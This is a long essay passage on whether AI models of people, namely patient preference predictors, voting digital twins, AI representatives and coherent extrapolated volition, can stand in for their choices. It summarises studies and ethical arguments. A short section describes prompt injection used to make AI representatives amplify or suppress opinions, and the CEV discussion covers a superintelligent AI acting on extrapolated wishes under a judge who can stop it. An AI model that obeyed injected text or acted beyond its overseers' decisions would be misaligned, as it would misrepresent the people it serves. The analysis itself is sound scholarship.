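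Patients also change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most people's wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. So a daughter who remembers exactly what her father told her two years ago could still be wrong about what he would say today.

Many surrogates feel stress, guilt and doubt about the decisions they make for patients, and for some this lasts for years. So there was reason to look for help both because patients often got the wrong treatment and because their families suffered from having to choose.

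### From population statistics to a model of one patient

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about their age, education, religion, health, attitudes and experiences, and about which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find patterns in the answers. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection, who may or may not want intensive care. The predictor would estimate her preference from the answers of thousands of similar people.

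Rid and Wendler considered three roles for the estimate. Doctors and family could simply discuss it. Doctors could also treat it as a weak default, which they follow unless the surrogate objects, or as a strong default, which they follow unless there is a compelling reason to think it conflicts with the patient's values. The weak default resembles the district's plan to build first and allow a veto, except that the patient whose choice the model predicts can't use the veto.

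Lamanna and Byrne suggested drawing on health records and social media as well. If people who "like" a right-to-die organisation usually want comfort-focused care at the end of life, a patient's own "like" would make her more likely to want the same. They also saw a danger in learning from past decisions. In one study of men with prostate cancer, the best predictor of a man's treatment was the kind of specialist he saw. Men who saw urologists mostly chose surgery, while men who saw radiation oncologists mostly chose radiotherapy. A model trained on these records would predict surgery with high confidence for anyone referred to a urologist. Its predictions would often be right, but they would reflect urologists' influence on their patients.

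The personalised version dates from 2024, when the bioethicist Brian Earp and colleagues proposed further training a language model on one patient's material. This could include emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses, and ideally the patient would have given permission while well. The result would be a digital twin that doctors and relatives could question about treatment. The proposal drew so many objections that the group wrote a long reply to all the published criticism they knew of, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026).

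### What the tests have found

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) built the first machine-learning predictor of patient preferences in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used the kind of data found in health records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, with the best model averaging 70.6% accuracy.

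The comparison with partners is the most useful part of this result, because the models and the partners predicted the same people's answers to the same question. The 70.6% figure is harder to interpret without knowing what share of participants wanted resuscitation. The survey also asked about only one well-known treatment, while families face many decisions that no survey has covered.

Language models have reached similar accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng reports that GPT-4, after seeing a sample of people's other choices, predicted their choices between treatments with 70.5% accuracy in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a further experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten and then levelled off.

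*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. The prototype uses a series of scenarios to learn what matters to a person, then suggests treatments and shows which values led to each suggestion. If participants saw the suggestions before they answered, some of the agreement could come from persuasion.

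Earp and colleagues also see promise in the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues, saying that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most human surrogates achieve. But the 85% was adjusted for people's own inconsistency, unlike the 68% for surrogates. Even the twins' unadjusted 69% isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' figure, because the answers in the twins' survey were harder to guess. The evidence so far supports the smaller claim that models can predict some treatment choices about as well as relatives do, and sometimes a little better.

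When Earp and colleagues wrote their reply, they had not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own design. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that the main barrier to using such models in hospitals is their design, which has to suit the decisions doctors face. In intensive care for severe brain injury, for example, a prediction is useful only if it arrives in time.

### A correct prediction from the wrong kind of data

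Suppose that 80% of widowers over 80 would refuse a ventilator. A hospital therefore withholds one from an 84-year-old widower, who would have refused it. Critics of Rid and Wendler's predictor say that the hospital did not respect his autonomy, because his own values and beliefs did not affect its decision. It would also have withheld the ventilator from a widower of the same age who loved his life.

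The personalised predictor was a response to this criticism, since it would draw on what the patient himself had written and done. Some critics still object. In *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?* (BMJ, 2024), Annoni argues that respecting autonomy involves more than delivering the "right" treatment. He would justify these tools by other benefits, such as honouring the patient's identity and easing the burden on the family.

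Earp and colleagues accept that satisfying someone's preferences is only part of respecting their autonomy. Funer and Hempeler report that Earp and colleagues treat respect as a matter of degree. Following a patient's explicit instructions shows more respect than following an inferred preference, which in turn shows more than ignoring what the patient wanted. That is a good answer in a hospital, because if the widower left no instructions, no method, including asking his daughter, will give him a part in the decision.

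### The verdict without the reasons

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox objected that respecting a patient means understanding and applying the reasoning behind his preferences, which takes a long and close acquaintance with him. A model might match his verdict by accident. (Both later helped to build the Swiss prototype, a turn of events that Earp and colleagues call ironic.)

In their reply, Earp and colleagues imagine a grandfather who would want treatment stopped if he were in a coma with less than a 25% chance of a full recovery. If his family knows this, they can act on it without knowing why he feels that way. Relatives often get a patient's wishes wrong, so they don't seem to know much about his reasons either. A language model could offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might point out that a patient named John wrote to a friend on a certain day in 1990 that he never wanted to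 be kept alive like the friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke.

This reply understates how much the grandfather's reasons matter when something happens that he didn't foresee. If he dreaded being a burden on his wife, and she has since died, his old preference may no longer apply, but a family that knew only the preference wouldn't realise this. John's email is more helpful because it shows what he was afraid of. Once the family has the email, though, it isn't clear what the model adds.

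### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, turns that thought into a dilemma. If the patient's records contain evidence of what she would want, her family should read it directly, along with its date and circumstances, which the model loses in training. If the records contain no such evidence, the model fills the gap with patterns learned from other people, so it has the same fault as the population predictor. It is also more misleading, because its predictions appear to be based on knowledge of the patient.

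Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. In one version, Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages would correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but the message itself is better evidence. In another version, Alice never wrote anything relevant, and the model still predicts her choice.

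In the most realistic version of the case, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and her messages often repeat this teaching. She recently told a friend that she had doubts, but hid them from her family. Marchegiani expects the model's prediction to follow the view Alice expressed more often, even though it may be out of date. She instead proposes a search tool that would quote Alice's relevant statements word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted into those for and against treatment. The family and doctors would then weigh them.

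Earp and colleagues had answered part of Marchegiani's argument in their reply, which they wrote before her article came out. Starke and Jox had also warned that a model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, because developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own material affects the model, and tests can show whether the adjustment works.

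The dilemma also leaves out weak evidence. Suppose a man has twice turned down surgery, stopped seeing friends when he could no longer walk to the pub, and once called his brother's nursing home a warehouse. None of these facts shows whether he would want the ventilator, but together they make a refusal more likely. Both a model and his daughter would have to base that conclusion partly on patterns in other people's behavior. Every prediction about a new situation combines such patterns with facts about the person, so using them is not in itself a flaw. But models may not do it well, since 500 personal answers did little to help the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested.

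The search tool has a similar weakness, because it leaves the interpretation to surrogates. Surrogates who had discussed a patient's wishes with him didn't predict them any better, so a page of quotations might not help either. Quoting private messages could also, as Marchegiani acknowledges, expose an affair or a loss of faith to the people the patient was hiding it from.

### Nobody can confirm the answer

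A patient who has lost capacity can't say whether a prediction was right, and he may die without regaining it. If he recovers, he may tell the doctors what he thinks now, but the illness may have changed him, so his answer may differ from the one he would have given before. Earp and colleagues point out that surrogates' predictions have the same problem, and that demanding certainty would rule out every method. They recommend comparing methods by how well they predict the choices of people who can still answer. Researchers could also ask patients who are about to lose capacity for their preferences, then ask again if they recover.

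The philosopher Ben Schwan asked whether the tool should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the choice that best fits his values. Earp and colleagues favor the latter. If a patient would have refused an intravenous drug only because he was terrified of needles, they don't think doctors should withhold it once he is unconscious.

This replaces a predicted choice with an extrapolated one. The man with the needle phobia says no, so a tool that correctly identifies his deeper values would be marked wrong in a study that compares predictions with stated choices. So would a surrogate who overrules his fear because of those values. The published accuracy figures therefore don't measure success at the task Earp and colleagues set. Someone would have to decide which of a patient's refusals express his values and which express only his fears, and a patient who is awake can dispute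 that decision.

Families and doctors could also find it hard to go against a prediction. Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making* warns that if the personalised predictor worked as well as its designers hope, they might become morally or even legally obliged to follow it. Earp and colleagues want its use to be optional and people to remain responsible for the decision. One of their reviewers doubted that this would be enough, because a family might feel obliged to use an optional tool, especially if decisions that seemed to go against the patient's wishes upset the hospital staff.

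### Signing the prediction in advance

Several of these problems would shrink if patients saw the predictions while they were well. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested using the personalised predictor to draft an advance directive, which the person could then correct and approve. Other commentators have proposed a similar "living will".

Suppose the model drafts a woman's answers for 20 situations, and she changes six of them. The model was right about her 70% of the time, which no test on other people could have revealed. More importantly, she has now made decisions about all 20 situations, including the 14 where she left the draft alone. If she later loses capacity, her doctors can follow her instructions, and the model's accuracy will matter only for situations the form doesn't cover.

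This works only if she reads the draft. A tired patient could approve 20 answers as carelessly as a programmer approves commands, and seeing the forecast might influence her. Asking her to answer a few questions before seeing the model's suggestions would give some protection against both.

Earp and colleagues welcome the idea, partly because decades of encouraging people to write directives have had limited success. They cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made patients more likely to receive the care they wanted. Funer and Hempeler would instead respond to this record by putting at least as much effort into digital tools that help people state their wishes as into tools that guess them, so that fewer families have to rely on a guess.

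### When the patient can be asked

Funer and Hempeler give two reasons for preferring stated wishes to predictions. The first is that a stated wish is direct evidence of what the patient wanted, while a prediction is only an inference. The second comes from the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who held that signing an advance directive is itself a way of deciding, though people sometimes mistake the directive for particularly good evidence of what someone would choose. A capable patient's informed choice is likewise "an act of will, not the mere expression of a preference". A prediction can provide evidence of what the patient would prefer, but the patient still hasn't made the decision.

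This explains why doctors can use predictions for some patients and not for others. An unconscious patient who left no instructions cannot decide, so the only alternative to a prediction is someone else's guess, whereas a patient who is awake can make the decision himself. If a model that is right 70.6% of the time replaced surrogates who are right 68% of the time, 26 more out of every 1,000 unconscious patients would get what they would have chosen. If the same model replaced the decisions of 1,000 patients who could speak for themselves, 294 would get something they would not have chosen.

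Better accuracy would reduce the 294, but doctors would still have to ask patients who can decide for themselves. Wilkinson and colleagues note that if a patient with capacity refuses a heart transplant, operating would ordinarily be wrong however much it would benefit him, and the surgeon might be guilty of assault. Lamanna and Byrne considered whether a highly accurate algorithm should make decisions even for patients with capacity. They concluded that routinely automating these decisions would be dehumanising, because people exercise their autonomy in the process of deciding.

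They would still let such a patient see the forecast. A man choosing a treatment for prostate cancer might learn that 90% of the patients most like him chose to wait, and that regret was more common among the other 10%. He could weigh this and decide for himself. Some of the researchers behind the personalised predictor have since proposed "digital life models", which would help capable adults imagine how they might later feel about a decision.

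A forecast of regret can be a good reason to talk to a patient again. Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure, made the news in 2008 by refusing a transplant. She later changed her mind, had the operation, and said at 18 that she was glad. Wilkinson and colleagues think that a reliable prediction of such a change would be a reason not to accept a child's refusal. But they treat the prediction as evidence about the child's best interests, and argue that a child's predicted future preferences can't justify substituted judgment the way an adult's former preferences can.

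Medical practice therefore offers little support for the district's AI predicting the votes of residents it could ask. If the plumber were in a coma on 1 May and the decision couldn't wait, a forecast from his records might be the best available way to take account of his wishes. Most of the residents, however, are only busy. Having too little time for 100 proposals is a real problem, but unlike an unconscious patient, they can still say which decisions they want to hand over and can later take those decisions back.

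## Can a model of a citizen stand in for the citizen?

A busy resident could hand some of her votes to an AI representative, an AI agent that speaks or votes for one person in a group decision. Isaac Asimov described a version of this in his short story "Franchise" (1955). A computer called Multivac picks one American, Norman Muller of Bloomington, Indiana, and uses his answers to its questions, along with other data, to work out how the 2008 presidential election would have gone, so the country doesn't need to hold it. Even Muller doesn't vote, but he ends up proud that the citizens have, through him, "exercised once again their free, untrammeled franchise".

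While Multivac models the electorate as a whole, augmented democracy, which César Hidalgo proposed in 2018, would give each citizen their own model. *Augmented Democracy* describes digital twins that would predict how their owners would vote on each bill before parliament. Owners could supply survey answers, reading habits or purchases, choose a prediction method from an open market, and correct the twin when it got a vote wrong. The twins' combined votes would show how much support a bill would have had if all the users had voted on it.

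Hidalgo proposes adding AI to direct democracy because people don't have enough attention to vote on everything themselves. In one round, Madrid let residents decide how to spend 30 million euros of public money, but only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean project put senate bills to the public for over a decade and drew a few thousand votes on each. Still, Hidalgo wants the digital twins to start as unofficial experiments with no legal force, and says the aim is never to hand democracy to "a senate of digital twins".

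### When is a representative faithful?

A district that used such twins would need a way to tell whether they represented their owners. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, proposed that a representative is faithful if the group reaches the outcome it would have reached with the person present. They consider this a better test than whether the twin says what the person would say. A twin can use different words without affecting the decision, while a small difference in what it says can grow over several rounds of discussion.

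Their measure of unfaithfulness can be written as

gap = max | E[Q(outcome with the people)] − E[Q(outcome with their representatives)] |

Q scores how well an outcome suits each participant, and E is the average over the ways the discussion might go. The maximum is the worst case across all the decision procedures and scoring rules under consideration. A gap of zero is perfect, but the group can still end up with a different outcome, as long as it suits the participants equally well.

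Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea using records of 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might accept, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms, then substituted the models' criticisms for either one person's or the whole group's. One participant accepted a tax on the rich but feared that a severe one would drive them abroad. The larger of the two trained models wrote a criticism with the same concern, while the smaller one wrote that the draft captured the nuances of the issue well.

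When trained models wrote the criticisms, the revised statements suited the participants about as well as the originals had. Untrained models did clearly worse. But the researchers used another AI model to estimate how well a statement suited people, and they acknowledge that real people's endorsement would be the firmer test.

When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, the final statement changed little, even when an untrained model wrote the replacement. They suspect that the mediator tends to ignore criticisms unlike the rest. If so, the criterion has a weakness, and a representative can pass it simply because the mediator would have ignored the person too.

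Large votes have the same problem. If the square wins by 560 votes to 440, a coin toss could cast the plumber's ballot without changing the result. Judged by the result, the coin would represent him faithfully, as it would any other single resident. But if coin tosses cast every ballot, the result would be random. A fair test has to replace all the residents together or include close votes that the plumber's ballot decides.

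Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate group decisions, so that designers could try out procedures before using them on people. They explicitly do not propose the representatives as substitutes for human accountability.

### How wrong votes add up

Hypothetically, the district could replace every resident's vote with an AI prediction. This time, 520 of its 1,000 residents favour the square and 480 oppose it. The AI predicts each vote with 75% accuracy, roughly what the best digital twins achieve on survey questions. How often does it predict the majority correctly?

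That depends on whose votes the AI gets wrong. If it is equally accurate for both sides, it correctly predicts 390 of the 520 supporters and mistakes 120 of the 480 opponents for supporters, so on average it forecasts 510 votes in favour, which is 10 over half instead of 20. If the errors are independent, chance also typically moves the total by about 14 votes in either direction, often enough to erase that margin.

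| | Even errors | Uneven errors |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters predicted correctly | 75% | 70% |
| Opponents predicted correctly | 75% | 80% |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 74.8% |
| Average forecast in favour | 51% | 46% |
| Chance of calling the majority wrongly | about 23% | over 99% |

In the second column, the AI misses slightly more supporters and slightly fewer opponents. Its overall accuracy barely changes, but the forecast falls to 46% and the result flips nearly every time. With these error rates, a proposal needs the support of more than 60% of residents before the AI is likely to approve it. The district would have a supermajority rule that nobody voted for and that is not in its constitution.

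Among 100,000 residents split in the same proportions, errors equally likely on both sides would almost never reverse the result, while the uneven errors would reverse it every time. If the district knew both error rates, it could correct the forecast. It would start with the 46%, subtract the 20% it would forecast if everyone were opposed, and divide by 50 points, the difference between the forecasts for universal support and universal opposition. This gives 52% again. But to learn the two rates, the district has to ask some residents how they would really vote.

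Errors do fall unevenly in practice. In one test, Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on the choices of half of the 267 volunteers in the Brazilian data, then used the models to predict the other half's choices between two proposals from their age, sex, education, location and politics. The best model predicted 77% of the choices correctly. The models usually did better than a rule that assumes left-wing voters support everything in Lula's programme and right-wing voters support everything in Bolsonaro's. But all six were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and more accurate for graduates than for everyone else, even when the training data was balanced between the groups. If graduates tended to favour the square and other residents tended to oppose it, the district would have the same kind of problem as in the table, but in the opposite direction.

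### Agents left to themselves

A public website has since let people try AI representatives on live questions. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform, where an agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions for them. The agent writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a statement for everyone to agree on, and ranks the proposed statements. A voting rule picks the winner. Agents can join discussions on a timer, so users may not know about most of the discussions their agents contribute to. At the time of the report, the platform had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

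Within each discussion, opinions that agents wrote on their own, from their notes, had an average similarity score of 0.745, where a higher number means that two texts are more alike. Opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents acting alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer notes didn't make an agent's opinions more distinctive. Agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity doesn't seem to come from a single model.

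Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people who did them may have had more unusual views to begin with. Agents with varied opinions could also all be wrong about their users. Still, the finding fits other researchers' observation that digital twins are more alike than the people they represent. An agent with nothing in its notes about a topic is likely to fall back on the language model's default opinion.

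As a safeguard, the platform lets users inspect, edit or withdraw anything their agents do in their name. Each week it also emails them about an action that another AI has flagged as likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the platform, 8 had ever revised one.

As with the district's veto, silence is hard to read: the other 83 may have been content, or they may never have looked.

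When users do correct the agent's notes, the edits change only what it writes in future. Opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are until the user finds each one. The platform also can't tell whether a user is correcting a mistake or has changed their mind. Low and colleagues point out that users have more to correct when an agent does more for them.

In the district, a twin that was 75% accurate would cast 25 wrong votes a year for each resident. To find them, a resident would have to check all 100 votes. At two minutes each, this would take over three hours, compared with the 17 hours she would need to decide everything herself. Few people will keep checking for long when most of the decisions they read about are fine.

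### People who were represented and people who took part

Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago directly compared people being represented by an AI with people taking part themselves. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked 746 Americans to help divide a budget between four priorities in AI safety. Each person went through three procedures in random order, on different topics.

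- They joined a discussion themselves, with four AI agents playing other members of the public.
- An AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them in a discussion of this kind.
- A single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget by itself, without any discussion.

On average, people rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they took part themselves, 6.9 when an AI represented them and 6.1 when they gave their opinion to a single AI. So they preferred a representative to the single AI, but still preferred to take part. Anthis and colleagues say that representatives closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part, but that figure comes from a longer questionnaire. On the 10-point scale, representatives closed about half the gap.

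The data don't support inaccuracy as the explanation for the remaining gap. Participants generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say, and controlling for those judgments explained virtually none of the difference. Their ratings of the procedure's fairness also didn't differ significantly between being represented and taking part. Some of the written comments suggest what was missing. One participant reported having "no agency in the discussion", and another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Because most participants thought their agent was accurate, the study can't show how much they would have minded an inaccurate one.

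Taking part also changed people more. Participants stated their preferred budget before and after each procedure, and it moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion, compared with 13.9 when an agent went for them. The difference is small, but it is a problem for the idea of a faithful representative. The criterion is what the group would have decided with the person present, and being present might have changed her mind. A twin could argue accurately for the view she held at the interview and still not reach the outcome she would have helped to reach.

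However, the participants were talking with AI agents, so the study doesn't compare representatives with an ordinary public meeting. Participants were evenly split on whether they would prefer a representative or a discussion with other humans. Some had already found it hard to keep up with the AI agents.

### What to tell your own agent

A person represented by an AI agent has new ways to gain influence. In a separate experiment, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions between agents representing invented people and varied the instructions those people gave. The final budget came closer to a person's wishes if they told their agent to write longer messages, cooperate less, or state its demands in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, though less than stating them honestly. Agents had more influence when they spoke later. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than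 the rest, and agents built on Mistral Large had less.

Two residents of the district with equally accurate twins might have unequal influence because one had learned to write "be stubborn" in the settings. If every resident did this, the advantage would presumably disappear, but the discussion would also lose much of its point. Simply counting predicted votes avoids this problem, since a stubborn twin's vote counts the same as a mild one's.

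People may also choose to tell their agents very little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, treat this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob. Each agent starts from a default guess about what people in general want. If a person reveals a share λ of their preferences, the agent will on average argue for

λ × (what the person wants) + (1 − λ) × (the default)

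The group decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person's loss is the squared distance between that decision and what they want, plus a penalty for revealing information. The penalty grows without limit as λ approaches 1, which represents full disclosure, so nobody in the model reveals everything.

Suppose the decision is how many street markets to hold each month, and the default is 4. The table uses the cost function from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples.

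| Alice wants | Bob wants | Alice reveals | Bob reveals | Decision in person | Decision by agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 | 67% | 67% | 7 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 89% | 89% | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 5 | 81% | 0% | 6 | 5.2 |

In the first row, Alice and Bob want exactly the same thing but don't get it, because each relies on the other to explain it and both agents stay too close to the default. In the second row, they want opposite things, so each has to reveal more to stop the other from pulling the decision toward their own preference. The result is what they would have agreed on in person.

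The third row is the most worrying for a district. Bob wants something close to the default, so he tells his agent nothing, and the decision is closer to what he wants than it would have been in a meeting. Alice has done all the work and is worse off. Such agents favour people the model already resembles, even if nobody intended this.

The model leaves out lying, and its cost function overstates the cost of real interviews. As this cost falls, the agents' decisions move closer to what people would decide themselves. Chen and colleagues also find that, despite the distortion, agents can leave the pair better off overall if taking part in person is burdensome enough.

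### Shareholders who never vote

Millions of people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers cast the votes at company meetings. Some large managers have begun to let investors choose between ready-made voting policies, but in a pilot at Vanguard only 2% of eligible investors did so. In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose giving each investor an AI representative trained on their stated preferences. It would vote on every proposal, explain its decisions, and accept corrections.

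The fund would add up the predictions in proportion to what each investor owns:

support = Σ vᵢ × πᵢ

Here vᵢ is an investor's share of the fund and πᵢ is the predicted probability that they would support the proposal. Fulay and colleagues would also allow the fund to round each prediction to a yes or a no first. If 1,000 investors with equal holdings each have a 60% chance of being in favour, adding the probabilities gives 60% support, while rounding gives 100%. Rounding would erase a minority of around 400 people, even though it assigns each person their most likely preference.

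Fulay and colleagues admit that delegating to AI could erode people's influence in the long run, but they argue that AI representatives for investors might increase it. An investor who has never voted loses nothing when a model votes for her, and she may begin to take an interest when it explains its votes. Their claim that such representatives are "incorruptible" is less convincing because of prompt injection, which Gudiño-Rosero examines in a thesis. In this attack, somebody submits text written to manipulate a language model, for instance by making it amplify one opinion or suppress another. A fund with a million AI representatives reading the same proposal would be an obvious target.

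### Everyone counted, or some people deciding

The argument for AI representatives is strongest when it starts from how people vote now. If only 200 of the district's 1,000 residents vote on the square, most of them retired homeowners, it could fail by 120 votes to 80 even though 520 residents want it. Twins that misjudged supporters and opponents at the same rate would approve it about three times in four. A rough count of all residents can be fairer than an exact count of those who voted. It includes people who find it harder to vote because they have two jobs, small children or poor eyesight.

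The argument against this is about legitimacy. People accept decisions they dislike partly because of how those decisions were made. Constituents choose their district councillor, she votes in public, and she can lose her seat, even though she may predict their wishes worse than a twin would and may ignore the wishes she knows about. Fulay and colleagues themselves treat the power to authorise representatives and hold them to account as fundamental to representation. A twin's owner can in principle do both, by choosing the twin and replacing it, but she has to notice that something is wrong, and the record of the 91 users suggests that most people won't be looking. Low and colleagues warn that agents which misrepresent people could distort decisions while appearing to show broad participation. Because twins always produce a turnout of 100%, they would also hide the lack of participation that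 a 20% turnout makes visible.

Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* raises a different objection. It argues that democracy is also supposed to develop citizens' ability to govern themselves, which a better way of adding up their preferences can't do. On this view, even a perfectly accurate model of a citizen would leave part of democracy's purpose unmet.

Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* describes a proposal by the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli that tries to keep citizens in charge by giving them the final vote. Digital twins would vote first, the authorities would publish the result, and the public would debate it. Citizens would then vote, changing their twin's choice if they disagreed. Swissinfo raises the worry that people may not bother to change it.

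How much this matters depends on how the system treats people who don't reply. The twins with uneven errors put support for the square at 46% when it is really 52%. If a silent resident's twin votes for her, the square passes only when more than two thirds of the residents vote for themselves. With 300 real votes and 700 predicted ones, it gets about 478 votes and fails, even though most of the people who voted supported it. If silence counts as an abstention instead, those 300 people decide, and the twins only start the debate.

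The district could instead do without twins and ask 250 randomly chosen residents to vote on each proposal. If they all answered, their majority would differ from the whole district's about 23% of the time, the same as for 1,000 twins with even errors, and the sample would have no built-in lean. Each resident would vote on about 25 proposals a year, which would take about four hours at ten minutes each. The plumber might not be drawn to vote on the market square, but other residents would make the choice, and he would know whom to argue with.

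Models could still supplement those real votes. The choices of a random 5% of Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian volunteers accounted for only about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points. A district that could get very few residents to vote would therefore have good reason to use such a model, but would need it less as more residents voted.

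## What changes when a system acts on what people would want after ideal reflection?

A perfect digital twin would give the answer its owner would give today. Under the fifth way of running the district, the AI instead acts on what each resident would want after ideal reflection. A resident who protests that she never wanted the square hasn't shown that the AI made a mistake, because it may have predicted her protest.

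Philosophers used idealised choices long before anyone thought of building them into a machine. crazy88, a pseudonymous writer, and a co-author trace the idea to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered the view that a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they could do. But a woman on her way to the cinema would do well to look up when the film starts, even though a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know. Peter Railton avoided this problem in 1986 by identifying a person's good with what a fully informed and rational version of them would want their actual self to want.

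### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligent AI should take its goal from the extrapolated choices of everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they met four conditions.

1. They knew more. Fred, who asks for box A, would ask for box B if he knew that the diamond was in it.
2. They thought faster, which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see a much simpler way after another week's thought.
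3. They were more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man called Steve out of hatred, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.
4. They had grown up further together. The AI has to model people arguing with and influencing one another, because nobody grows up alone in a padded cell.

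The third condition does more than correct mistakes, because its result depends on a decision to give people's wishes about their own character priority over their other wishes. Fred's hatred is as real as his hope of outgrowing it, but the AI acts on the hope because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by his earlier plan.

The word "coherent" refers to a restriction on what the AI may do. LessWrong, an online forum, quotes Yudkowsky explaining that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of what people would want and keep options open elsewhere. In an example from Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI stops people from being turned into paperclips by an AI, because nearly everyone would agree on reflection that they don't want this. It doesn't interfere with their choice of pizza toppings, since they would still disagree about those.

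For Yudkowsky, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity could counter a weak, confused preference of 60%. If each person in the minority cared eight times as much as each person in the majority, the minority would win by 80 to 60, but someone would first have to decide how to compare how much different people care.

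The AI uses three measures to judge how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If the plumber could easily end up on either side, his extrapolated choice has a lot of spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone who wouldn't want a banana if he got one, but would complain if he didn't, has a muddled wish.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today.

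In Yudkowsky's scheme, as spread, muddle and distance increase, the case for doing something weakens much faster than the case for preventing it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut down or call a programmer instead of guessing.

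### A first procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky did not expect programmers to get all this right. He describes CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure for working out which procedure people would really want. Its replacement might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a constitution, a legislature, or no AI at all. Before he finished the essay, he moved his rules about coherence out of the core of the design, because if every large change needed wide agreement, people might never agree widely enough to change that rule.

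The same reasoning led him to extrapolate humanity's wishes collectively. A procedure that granted each person's wishes separately could never change the rules for how those wishes interact, so any mistake in the rules would be permanent. Extrapolating everyone's wishes together could still lead to a decision to let individuals go their own way.

Even so, the starting point may have permanent effects. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. The programmers' choices could have a huge effect on the future, but so could something as trivial as a bird chirping outside their window. He finds this acceptable as long as people end up somewhere nice to live.

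Living people still make some decisions. Where the future depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should wait for people to make them. Once people are wise enough that their decisions rarely clash with what they would want on reflection, their direct votes could determine the result. Until then, Yudkowsky expects people would want only a kind of emergency first aid from the AI, leaving them to do most of humanity's work themselves.

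Somebody might also look at the predicted future before the AI starts. Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge, who would answer only yes or no. He would let programmers stop the AI but not ask for particular changes, because then they would be steering the future themselves. He would also limit them to about three attempts, since people who kept rejecting results until they found one they liked would in effect be choosing it.

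A judge who reviews the extrapolated outcome has present-day values and may reject what people would want after ideal reflection. Yudkowsky points out that an American from 1800, shown the country in 2000, might have welcomed the end of slavery but recoiled from interracial marriage. An Arbital article describes ancient Greeks who check their own extrapolation and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in battle. If they don't check, however, a fault in the program might turn their world into paperclips. To reduce the programmers' temptation to meddle, the article suggests shutting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the judge says no, so that the programmers learn only the verdict.

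It also suggests a check in which the AI would extrapolate the wishes of the project's contributors separately. Those extrapolated contributors, rather than any living person, would approve or reject the result for everyone.

### Why Yudkowsky would not try it first

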